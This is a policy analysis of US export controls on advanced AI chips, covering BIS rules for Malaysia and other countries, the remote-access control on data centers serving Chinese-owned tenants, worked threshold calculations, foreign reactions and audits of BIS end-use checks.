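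| National validated end user | Approved companies headquartered anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau | About 320,000 H100s per company and country through 2027 |
| Ordinary license | Companies without approval | About 50,000 H100s for all of them together in each country through 2027 |
| Small orders | Most companies | About 1,700 H100s a year |

The universal approval was the most generous because it covered data centers in many countries at once. But a company with this approval could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

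For an American hyperscaler with the equivalent of 1 million H100s, the limits would have been:

- at least 500,000 in the United States
- at most 250,000 in all the middle countries together
- at most 70,000 in Malaysia, or in any other single middle country

The hyperscaler would have had to place chips in at least four middle countries to use its full 25%. Its 70,000 chips in Malaysia would still have exceeded the 50,000 available to Malaysia's unapproved companies combined.

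The percentages were much less useful to a small company. An approved neocloud with 20,000 chips could have placed only 1,400 in Malaysia, fewer than the small-order route allowed in a year.

No company ever had to comply with these limits. Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, and the baseline security duties for validated end users from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and in mid-2026 Miller Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS had still not formally rescinded it. BIS did so in the November 2026 rule, writing that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." There is therefore no evidence of how well the tiers would have worked.

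Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and a license exception for chip manufacturing, but removed the control on model weights.

### Two orders in Malaysia

The November 2026 rule has a much simpler test for Malaysia and the four other countries with a raised risk of diversion. The test is whether the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

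Suppose an American hyperscaler and a Malaysian cloud company each place the earlier order for 2,000 eight-chip servers near Kuala Lumpur. This time, the site has all the power it needs, and no Chinese company is involved as owner or tenant. The two orders differ only in the buyer.

The seller supplying the hyperscaler confirms where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, ships the servers and reports the sale to BIS. The seller supplying the Malaysian company has to apply for a license and wait, which could take a long time given the licensing backlog at BIS. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, the 16,000 chips would bring in about $16 million a month, so a six-month wait would delay about $98 million of revenue. Meanwhile, the Malaysian company may be paying for an empty building, and its customers can rent from the hyperscaler instead.

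The difference between the two buyers is recent:

| Rules | American hyperscaler | Malaysian cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No license | No license |
| AI Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it | No individual license for an approved company within its limits | License, or approval as a national validated end user |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | No license in practice | No license in practice |
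| Since November 19, 2026 | No license, but the seller reports the sale | License |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Malaysian company's order would have used 256 million of the 790 million TPP allowed for all unapproved companies in the country, or nearly a third. The summary of the November 2026 rule includes no such national limit, so the new rule may be easier on local companies in that respect. But the AI Diffusion Rule also offered the Malaysian company a way to become a trusted buyer. The new exclusion does not, because it depends on where a company's parent has its headquarters, which an audit cannot change.

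The requirement also applies to second-hand servers. If the hyperscaler sold its old servers to the Malaysian company in 2029, the sale would need a license because it would be an in-country transfer to a buyer without an American parent. This assumes that the rule would still be in force and the chips would still exceed the threshold.

Some Malaysian companies may benefit indirectly from the exclusion. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers American "ultimate consignees or end users." A local landlord can presumably still lease a building to an American company that brings its own servers. Whether the exclusion applies is less clear if the landlord owns the servers and rents them to the American company, because that may depend on who counts as the end user.

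Both sellers also have to watch for Chinese tenants, because the exclusion does not extend to the rule's control on remote access.

### The Gulf licenses

Companies headquartered in the United States still need a license to send chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. The license requirement for those two countries is older than the one for the five newly listed countries, and the November 2026 exclusion covers only those five. Microsoft can therefore send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license but needs one for Abu Dhabi.

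BIS has used Gulf licenses to set conditions for individual companies. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had received licenses in September, based on strict technology safeguards, for chips equivalent to 60,400 Nvidia A100s in the UAE. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorized the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements that the department called rigorous but did not specify in its announcement.

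These were large approvals. A GB300 chip has a TPP of about 60,000, so 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of roughly 2.1 billion. That is more than two and a half times what all of a country's unapproved companies could have bought through 2027 under the AI Diffusion Rule.

A company may have to change a lot to become acceptable to American officials. They had worried about G42's links to China, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A foreign company can evidently become a known buyer, at least if its government backs it and it is important enough for Washington to negotiate with. A Malaysian start-up probably can't get that kind of attention from Washington.

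Individual terms let BIS respond to the risks of a particular buyer. But a company that wants the same treatment as G42 has to guess at much of what it would need to offer, while the general requirements for validated end users are in the regulations.

### Approved chip designers

BIS applies the same idea at the start of the supply chain, where factories sell to chip designers they may not know. It issued the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), in January 2025, after it emerged that Huawei had used shell companies to buy from TSMC.

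A follow-up rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways for a factory to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip. They rely on approved designers, approved packaging companies (which enclose and test the finished silicon) and authorized designers. To join an approved list, a company applies to the bureau, and its application goes through the End-User Review Committee, which also decides on validated end users.

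Authorized designers do not need to be on the approved list, but they have to meet the rule's criteria, including where they are based. Their easiest terms were due to end on April 13, 2026. BIS postponed that date a few days beforehand, which suggests that moving designers onto the list was taking longer than planned.

A young company that is not on the list may have to persuade the factory that its chip is not meant for data centers. Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a 5-nanometer phone processor with 15 billion transistors. A count below 30 billion can help overcome the presumption that a chip is meant for data centers, but the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome it for designers in places that need a license for AI chips, which now include Singapore. The start-up may therefore need BIS approval even though it neither makes AI chips nor wants to buy them.

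Companies can apply to join the designer lists, which is an advantage over the American exclusion for data centers. A list of names is also easy for a factory to use, though it needs updating whenever a listed company changes hands.

### The competition objection

Critics object that such rules favor the American hyperscalers. These companies now avoid a wait that their local competitors in five countries face. Customers who cannot wait will go to the hyperscalers, which increases their market share. The added concentration, which the rules helped to produce, may then look like a reason to entrust the market to a few large companies.

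Partner countries also complain that the rules leave less room for a domestic industry. Malaysia, for example, can still host data centers, but the easiest way to get one is to let an American company own the chips. A government that wants computing power under its own control has to ask the US government for it.

Supporters of these rules usually reply that unknown buyers carry more risk. A one-year-old company with a hidden owner and no visible source of money is more likely than Microsoft to resell its servers, and BIS would be careless to treat them alike. A license requirement also lets officials review an order before the chips leave, while they are still easy to stop, without banning the sale.

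This is a good argument for checking unknown buyers, but it does not justify the distinction BIS makes. Telekom Malaysia, a large listed company, needs a license for chips in Malaysia, while a cloud company founded in Delaware last month does not, as long as it is actually headquartered in the United States and has no foreign parent. The validated end user program handled this better because it was based on a review of the company itself.

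The best arguments for the American exclusion are practical. BIS can check where a company is headquartered much faster than it can review a security plan, and US investigators can more easily demand records from an American company or prosecute its managers. Not having to license hyperscalers' orders also gives BIS more time to review doubtful ones. But the same arguments support a faster procedure for any foreign company that accepts audits and keeps assets within reach of US courts.

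Small American neoclouds get the same exclusion in the five countries as Amazon or Google, so it is a slight overstatement to say the rules protect only giants. The AI Diffusion Rule favored large companies more directly, because its limits were percentages of what a company already owned.

### Reactions to the November rule

BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is already in force, but companies and governments can comment until January 19, 2027. Certain shipments already in transit have a conditional 30-day grace period.

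Investors reacted first, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data center business, fell by as much as 19% during trading on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, but Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply, AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and help with the licenses.

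Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the US check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The two governments then agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Singapore may hope to earn as a country the trust that the rule gives only to American companies.

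The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes BIS for never explaining why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data center. The license requirement could also affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government wants to buy, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*. If so, a public body of a friendly country would need a license, while an American start-up in São Paulo would not.

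Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on December 1 that the country would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar argued that Malaysia needs American investment, including a $15 billion Google project, and has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its chip industry. The license requirement concerns chips arriving in Malaysia, however, so he may have been describing a separate part of the trade talks.

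Malaysia also has a more basic enforcement problem, which is that it doesn't know who has the chips. It has approved 117 data center projects and planned to notify all of them of the US requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari has asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, because Malaysian authorities lack proper records of them. The new license applications and sales reports should give BIS much of that list for future shipments. But US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, so Malaysia will get the names only if Washington decides that sharing them is in the US interest.

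## Checking who uses the chips over a network

Malaysia could not tell who uses Nvidia's chips even if it had a complete list of the companies importing them. The users may be customers in other countries who rent the chips from a cloud company, and often only that company has their names. Until November 2026, US export law mostly let the cloud company decide how thoroughly to check where its customers were headquartered.

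### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Virginia, the chip stays in Virginia and the company receives only the results of its calculations. BIS reasoned similarly that letting foreigners use software on American servers was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

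After BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, an American seller needed a license to send a single A100 to China, but a cloud company could generally rent a thousand of them to a Chinese customer without a license. Chinese companies soon took advantage of this. iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, rented A100s through cloud providers and other third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*).

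Cloud companies had begun to check customers as well as being checked themselves, because the May 2025 guidance and the January 2026 conditions for chip sales to China both rely on them to screen their tenants. Under the November 2026 rule, a cloud company can also need a license to take on a tenant.

### Earlier plans for checking tenants

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have made cloud companies identify any customer using enough computing power to develop one of the most advanced AI models. The government would set the threshold with the industry and revise it as technology changed, so that the requirement would not affect ordinary developers. The Commerce Department would need more technical staff to support it. Other countries would need similar rules, since a customer turned away by an American cloud company could go to a foreign one.

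Egan and Heim mainly argued that controlling access is more precise than controlling sales. A government that blocks a chip sale also blocks every harmless use of the chip, while a cloud company can limit or cut off a single customer. They also wanted the scheme to go beyond export controls and warn the government of sudden advances in AI by developers from any country.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that adopted part of this idea. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including those that came through foreign resellers. Companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, identify the owners of corporate customers, and report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

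The proposal came from two presidential orders. The first, in January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and the second, in October 2023, added the reports on AI training. The identity checks had no minimum size because a hacker may need only one server. For AI chips, such checks would have required a lot of paperwork about customers too small to matter. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule.

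The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, and the Senate has its own bill, S. 3519, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). It does not appear to have become law, since an account of congressional action from mid-November still mentions only the House vote. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

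### How section 744.24 works

Without waiting for the new statute, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR in its November 2026 rule. The section controls the chips in a data center but not the rental of their computing power. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Wiley concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it.

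"Knowledge" has the same meaning here as elsewhere in the EAR. The knowledge requirement protects a deceived seller more than the headquarters test does. A seller that believes a convincing lie about the buyer's tenants may not have had knowledge, but it may still be liable if the lie was about the buyer's parent.

The control applies to computing power above 12,000,000 TPP. BIS counts the power that a data center provides "directly or indirectly," so a Chinese company cannot avoid the control by renting through a reseller. Morrison Foerster points out that the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply either. A server maker therefore cannot avoid the control by building controlled chips into a larger foreign machine.

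A change in who uses the chips after the sale can also require a license. Suppose a Dutch cloud company buys chips in January 2027 for European tenants, and a Chinese company rents most of them in June. The original seller did nothing wrong, but the cloud company needs a license for the change of use, even though the chips have not moved. A company that bought the chips second-hand would also need a license for such a change.

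BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to Chinese-owned buyers. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a Rubin chip than of buying one.

#### Recommender systems

BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, which recommends videos on TikTok, and to Alibaba, which runs online shops. It is also the hardest part of the control for a cloud company to check, because a customer could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

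#### Ninety days for existing services

A data center that provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule appeared has 90 days from November 19, 2026, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions." BIS requires the license itself by that date, so applying in time may not be enough. Because BIS has a licensing backlog, a data center could meet every condition and still miss the deadline.

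#### Data centers in the United States

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the control as covering data centers anywhere, which seems too broad. BIS applies the license requirement to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, which do not include deliveries within the United States. A Chinese company can therefore probably still rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia, unless another control applies, such as the one on training models for military intelligence. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap because it covers remote access as well as the movement of chips.

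BIS may have left the gap on purpose. US investigators can demand records from a data center in Virginia much more easily than from one in Johor, so the government may prefer Chinese companies to rent chips in the US, where it can watch them.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that a data center can provide to these customers without needing a license:

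number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip, rounded down

| Chip | TPP | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403.8 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 85.7 | 85 |

The limit is about 750 H200 chips or 85 Rubin chips, which is one full rack of 72 plus 13 from a second. The limit will shrink further as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

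In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) considers the threshold so low that it covers almost any AI data center. That is true of a site whose main tenant is Chinese, but a site with mostly European tenants could rent a single Rubin rack to Chinese companies and stay within the threshold.

The limit is also low compared with what the most advanced models need. The AI Diffusion Rule used 10^26 operations as its threshold for controlling a model's weights. Assume that chips run at 40% of their maximum dense speed during training:

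- 2,403 A100s, using 16-bit numbers, perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year and would need almost 11 years to reach 10^26.
- 85 Rubins, using 8-bit numbers, perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations a year and would need a little over five years.

A tenant that stays within the threshold therefore cannot train a frontier model there in any reasonable time, although it could adapt an existing model or run one for customers. The low limit makes most sense as a defense against companies splitting a training run across providers. To finish the same training in six months, a company would have to rent 85 Rubins from each of 11 unconnected providers and make them work together. Training needs very fast links between chips, so much of that computing power would be wasted.

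### A tenant check

In a hypothetical example, a German cloud company has linked data centers in Germany, Sweden and Finland, all equipped with Rubin chips. A Singapore company that makes video software asks to rent 40 of the chips in Germany.

To check the applicant's identity, the provider looks it up in the Singapore company register, calls it on a number found independently, and confirms that the person signing the contract works there. The company was founded in 2023 and sells a real product. An identity check like the one in the 2024 proposal might well end here, having found nothing suspicious.

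The applicant's ultimate parent is a Cayman Islands holding company that owns all its shares. The parent's Cayman address belongs to a firm that provides addresses for thousands of companies, so the registration is little evidence of where the parent has its headquarters. Because the parent's managers work in Hangzhou, a cautious provider would treat the applicant as Chinese. BIS expects data centers to look for direct and indirect ownership or control, so a check that stopped at the Singapore company would be hard to defend.

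The applicant wants an affiliate in Hong Kong to pay the bills. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the payment fits what the provider has found out about the owner, but it proves nothing, since many European companies have offices there. A payment from an unrelated company would be more worrying, because it could mean the applicant is renting the chips for someone else.

The provider asks applicants and existing customers whether they will let others use the chips. One existing customer, a Dutch reseller with 60 chips in Finland, says that 25 of them serve the Irish subsidiary of a games company in Shenzhen.

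**Total use.** The provider then adds up what Chinese-owned companies use at all three sites:

| Tenant | Site | Rubin chips rented | For companies with Chinese parents | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Singapore video company (new) | Germany | 40 | 40 | 5.6 million |
| Research office of a Shanghai carmaker | Sweden | 30 | 30 | 4.2 million |
| Dutch reseller | Finland | 60 | 25 | 3.5 million |
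| **Total** | | **130** | **95** | **13.3 million** |

The new contract would take the provider over the threshold. The provider could offer the Singapore company 30 chips, which would bring the total to 11.9 million TPP, or apply for a license before providing all 40. If the video company uses the chips only to recommend videos, the exception may apply, but the provider would want evidence of that beyond the company's own statement.

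The answer also depends heavily on whether the reseller names its customers. If it had refused, a cautious provider would have had to count all 60 of the reseller's chips. With the carmaker's 30, that would have come to 12.6 million TPP, putting the provider over the threshold before the Singapore company had rented anything.

A reseller has a good commercial reason to refuse to give the provider its customer list, because the provider could use the list to approach those customers directly. The reseller could instead give the names to an independent auditor, who would tell the provider only how many chips count toward the total. The provider would still have to trust the auditor's work and would need a new figure whenever the reseller's customers changed.

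#### How the total is counted

In the example, the provider adds together different tenants at different sites. Both steps need some explanation.

BIS counts linked sites together. Copying data between sites counts as a link, and many cloud companies do this so that their service continues when one building loses power. If the three sites in the example were separate, none would come close to the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

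It is less clear whether different tenants' computing power is added together. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries and in another to access for "an entity" from one of them. If each company has its own limit, the largest tenant in the example uses only 5.6 million TPP and the provider needs no license. Counting all the tenants together is safer and seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because separate limits would let twenty Chinese companies rent twenty times as much from the same building.

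Another difficulty is that TPP measures how powerful a set of chips is, regardless of how long a tenant uses them. A company that rents 100 Rubins for an afternoon may exceed a limit that a company renting 80 for a year does not, even though the second does far more computing. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up TPP worth raising in companies' comments to BIS. Those comments are due only four weeks before existing services need their licenses.

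### What billing data show

A cloud company's billing records already contain much of the data for this check. They normally show the type and number of chips, the site, the hours and the account that pays. The company can add up a customer's use across sites and notice when a small customer suddenly becomes a large one.

The provider has to look at the largest number of chips a customer uses at the same time, not just the monthly total. A bill for 28,800 Rubin chip-hours over 30 days could mean 40 chips for the whole month, with a combined TPP of 5.6 million, or 400 chips for three days, with a combined TPP of 56 million. Only the second exceeds the threshold. The provider's detailed records should show the peak number of chips even if the invoice does not.

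The records also provide clues about what the chips are used for. Hundreds of chips running at a constant rate for weeks suggest training. Use that rises in the evening and falls at night suggests a public service, and the time of the peak may suggest where the users live. These clues are weak. For example, Singapore and Beijing share a time zone, and a model that analyzes satellite images can produce the same usage pattern as one that edits home videos.

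A tenant who rents through a reseller does not appear in the provider's billing records, because the reseller pays the bill. The provider may notice connections from Chinese internet addresses, but users can hide these by connecting through another country. Chip-hours also don't show who owns the customer. Billing data are therefore good for measuring how much computing a known tenant uses, but much less useful for identifying tenants.

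A week before the rule appeared, The Information reported that the draft would require data centers to check both who their users were and the purpose of their work (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). But in the summary of the final rule, BIS asks specifically about ownership and control. The purpose still matters for the recommender exception and for the older controls on military use.

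To know for certain what a customer is using the chips for, a provider would have to inspect the customer's programs and data. Contracts and privacy law often forbid this, and a drug company or a bank would not accept it from a supplier. A provider can instead ask each large customer to describe its work and compare the answer with how it uses the chips. This would expose a careless lie, such as a customer claiming to run a shopping site when its chips use exactly the same amount of power day and night for three months.

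### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of data centers that already rented chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable."

Cloud companies have a strong defense. BIS had said twice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and Wiley writes that US export controls did not bar remote access before the new rule. The House would have had little reason to vote for new powers over remote access if BIS already had them. Latham & Watkins links the vote to what many saw as a gap in BIS's authority.

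The opinions may not protect every arrangement. They dealt with the rental, but a data center also has to receive its chips lawfully. BIS describes the older license requirement as covering chips "for" entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If a company in Malaysia bought servers at the request of one Chinese tenant, which chose the model, paid in advance and used all of them, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant. That argument would be much weaker against a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese customer.

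If the original delivery of the servers was a violation, it could lead to penalties, and General Prohibition 10 would bar anyone who knew of the violation from repairing or upgrading them. A data center applying for a license by February also has to describe its existing service to BIS, and a company with doubts about how it got its chips may hesitate to do so.

### Who wrote the rule

Companies with questions about this rule would normally ask BIS, but BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan).

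One possible explanation is a disagreement within the administration. According to 황, Axios reported a few days before the rule appeared that President Trump had ordered stricter action against chip smuggling to China but that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had held it up. The report doesn't establish that this is why others wrote the rule, but the statement that BIS issued it at their "direction" is consistent with that explanation.

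The rule is binding whoever wrote it, because BIS issued it under its own authority. But its authorship could make it harder to apply, because BIS officials will have to decide what counts as a linked data center and which programs are recommender systems, and they may need to ask other departments what the authors meant.

### Lost business

Banks reacted within days by slowing or pausing financing for Asian data centers that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. Four loans totaling $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but nobody has reported a canceled deal. Banks want clauses on export controls before they lend.

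Much more money could be at risk. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Only part of that depends on Chinese demand. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market for such computing power in Southeast Asia.

Some operators depend on very few tenants. 황 reports that DayOne, a Singaporean data center company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance, and 84.3% from its two largest. In October, DayOne obtained about $3.67 billion in additional financing to expand in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

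A company like DayOne is easy to check because an official who identifies two tenants has accounted for more than four-fifths of its revenue. But DayOne has loans to repay, so it cannot simply turn away a customer that provides 69% of that revenue. This gives it a strong reason to seek a license or an exception, and would give a less honest company a strong reason to disguise the tenant.

The banks may be useful checkers. A lender that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if a tenant has to leave will want to know who the tenant is, and it can refuse the loan if it doesn't get an answer. It usually asks before the data center is built, when a refusal is most effective. But its interest is in being repaid, so it may accept a restricted tenant that pays reliably and uses a data center in a country that BIS does not watch closely.

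### The hyperscalers' own Chinese tenants

The hyperscalers do not publish how much AI computing power they themselves rent to Chinese companies, so the amount is hard to estimate. One of the few specific indications is Dylan Patel's remark in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. Patel did not say how many chips were involved or where they were, and Oracle and Google may have changed their business since.

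A hyperscaler would exceed the threshold if Chinese customers used even a tiny share of its computing power. If it has 1 million chips as powerful as the H200 in linked data centers abroad, their combined TPP is about 16 billion, and the threshold of 12 million is 0.075% of that. For the invented Malaysian company with 2,000 servers, the threshold is 4.7% of its computing power. To stay below the threshold, a hyperscaler must either turn away nearly all Chinese customers for AI chips at those sites or keep the sites separate.

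A hyperscaler has good reason to check who uses its chips. At $2 an hour and 70% use, 750 chips of this kind bring in about $9 million a year. If a hyperscaler rented slightly more than 750 to Chinese companies, it could need a license for new chips at every linked site, including chips for its other customers. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers would be foolish to risk licensing delays for $9 million. If a Chinese customer is worth billions, the hyperscaler has more reason to apply for a license, and BIS then learns about the customer from the application.

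A small provider also loses more by turning a customer away. A tenant that wants 200 Rubins is a tenth of the business of a neocloud that has 2,000 of them, but a negligible share of the business of a hyperscaler with a million chips.

Concentration also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent without a license. If BIS adds all Chinese tenants together, each data center, or group of linked data centers, can provide up to 12 million TPP:

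license-free computing power = number of unlinked providers × 12,000,000 TPP

If each provider links all its sites, five hyperscalers could provide at most 60 million TPP in total, or 425 Rubins. Five hundred neoclouds could provide 6 billion TPP, or 42,500 Rubins, while all obeying the rule. A Chinese developer could not easily train a large model on chips scattered among 500 companies, but it could run a finished chatbot on them, because each group of 85 chips can answer its own users without communicating with the others.

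The hyperscalers' advantage is smaller if they split their networks into many unlinked parts, since each part would then have its own limit. A tenant with a false identity can also hide more easily among a hyperscaler's many accounts than at a neocloud with twelve customers. Chinese companies were already looking for more capacity before the rule took effect. On November 12, Reuters reported that large Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure computing power from Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, according to 황.

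## How the buyer's answers are verified after delivery

Sellers and cloud companies learn most of what they know about a customer from the customer, and a true answer can become false within months. Six methods can test these answers after delivery.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | A shipment that BIS considers risky | A US official visits the site and looks for the goods | A rating of the buyer | The buyer may know about the visit in advance |
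| Host government's help | A US request for a visit | Local officials arrange it | Access to the site | They delay or refuse |
| Exporter report | A completed sale | The seller reports it to BIS | A record of the delivery | It covers only the delivery |
| Independent audit | The buyer's inventory and access to the site | An outside firm counts the servers | A certificate for one date | The servers can leave the next day |
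| Serial-number reconciliation | The seller's list and the buyer's list | Somebody compares them | Missing and unexpected chips | A buyer can list chips it no longer has |
| Location reporting | A message to the chip | A server times the chip's reply | The farthest the chip can be | A disconnected chip sends no reply |

### Visits by US officials

A BIS specialist begins an end-use check by searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy, then visits the site, looks for the goods and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the goods lawfully, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company. After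 an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist should put the company on an internal watch list, which brings extra scrutiny to its future license applications.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, found problems at most of these stages. Eight specialists chose the visits largely by hand from millions of shipping records. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, another at shipments up to five years old. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined, 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's central system. For seven, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's report. BIS added one company rated "unverified" to the watch list 706 days after closing the check, and it never added 15 others.

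BIS replied that almost 20% of the 676 checks had a bad result, which shows that the visits do find violations and doubtful companies. But BIS was trying to pick the riskiest shipments, so the figure is weak evidence about the shipments it didn't check.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 visits there in the five years to September 2024, and 99 were still open in its system. In 23 of those 99 cases, nobody had made the visit, which BIS managers learned from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement.

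Both audits cover all kinds of goods. The 23 shipments that nobody checked were worth $1.75 million in total, about as much as six AI servers. But AI chips go through the same process, and advance notice makes checks on them especially weak. A dishonest data center can use the time to borrow servers, although notice also helps an honest one find its paperwork. Even a successful visit does not identify the data center's tenants.

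### The host government's part

US officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect a data center in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022) describes host governments that ignore the bureau's requests, prevent a visit or refuse to schedule it in time.

If a check on a company does not take place within 60 days of the request, BIS adds the company to its public Unverified List, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. A company on that list cannot receive goods under license exceptions, and it must sign a statement before it can receive goods that need no license. If its government still blocks the check after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the much stricter Entity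 List.

In October 2022, BIS put 31 Chinese companies and institutes on the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory, and removed nine others that it had verified. Listing can punish an honest company for its government's actions. It also works only on companies that want more American goods, so a smuggler that has already resold its servers has little to lose.

A cooperative host government can be more useful than a US officer because it can compare customs records with electricity use and send its own inspectors. Singapore has offered this kind of help, but Malaysia still lacks a list of importers.

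### How many visits BIS can make

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The figures below come from that testimony, except the agency-wide figures, which come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
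| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
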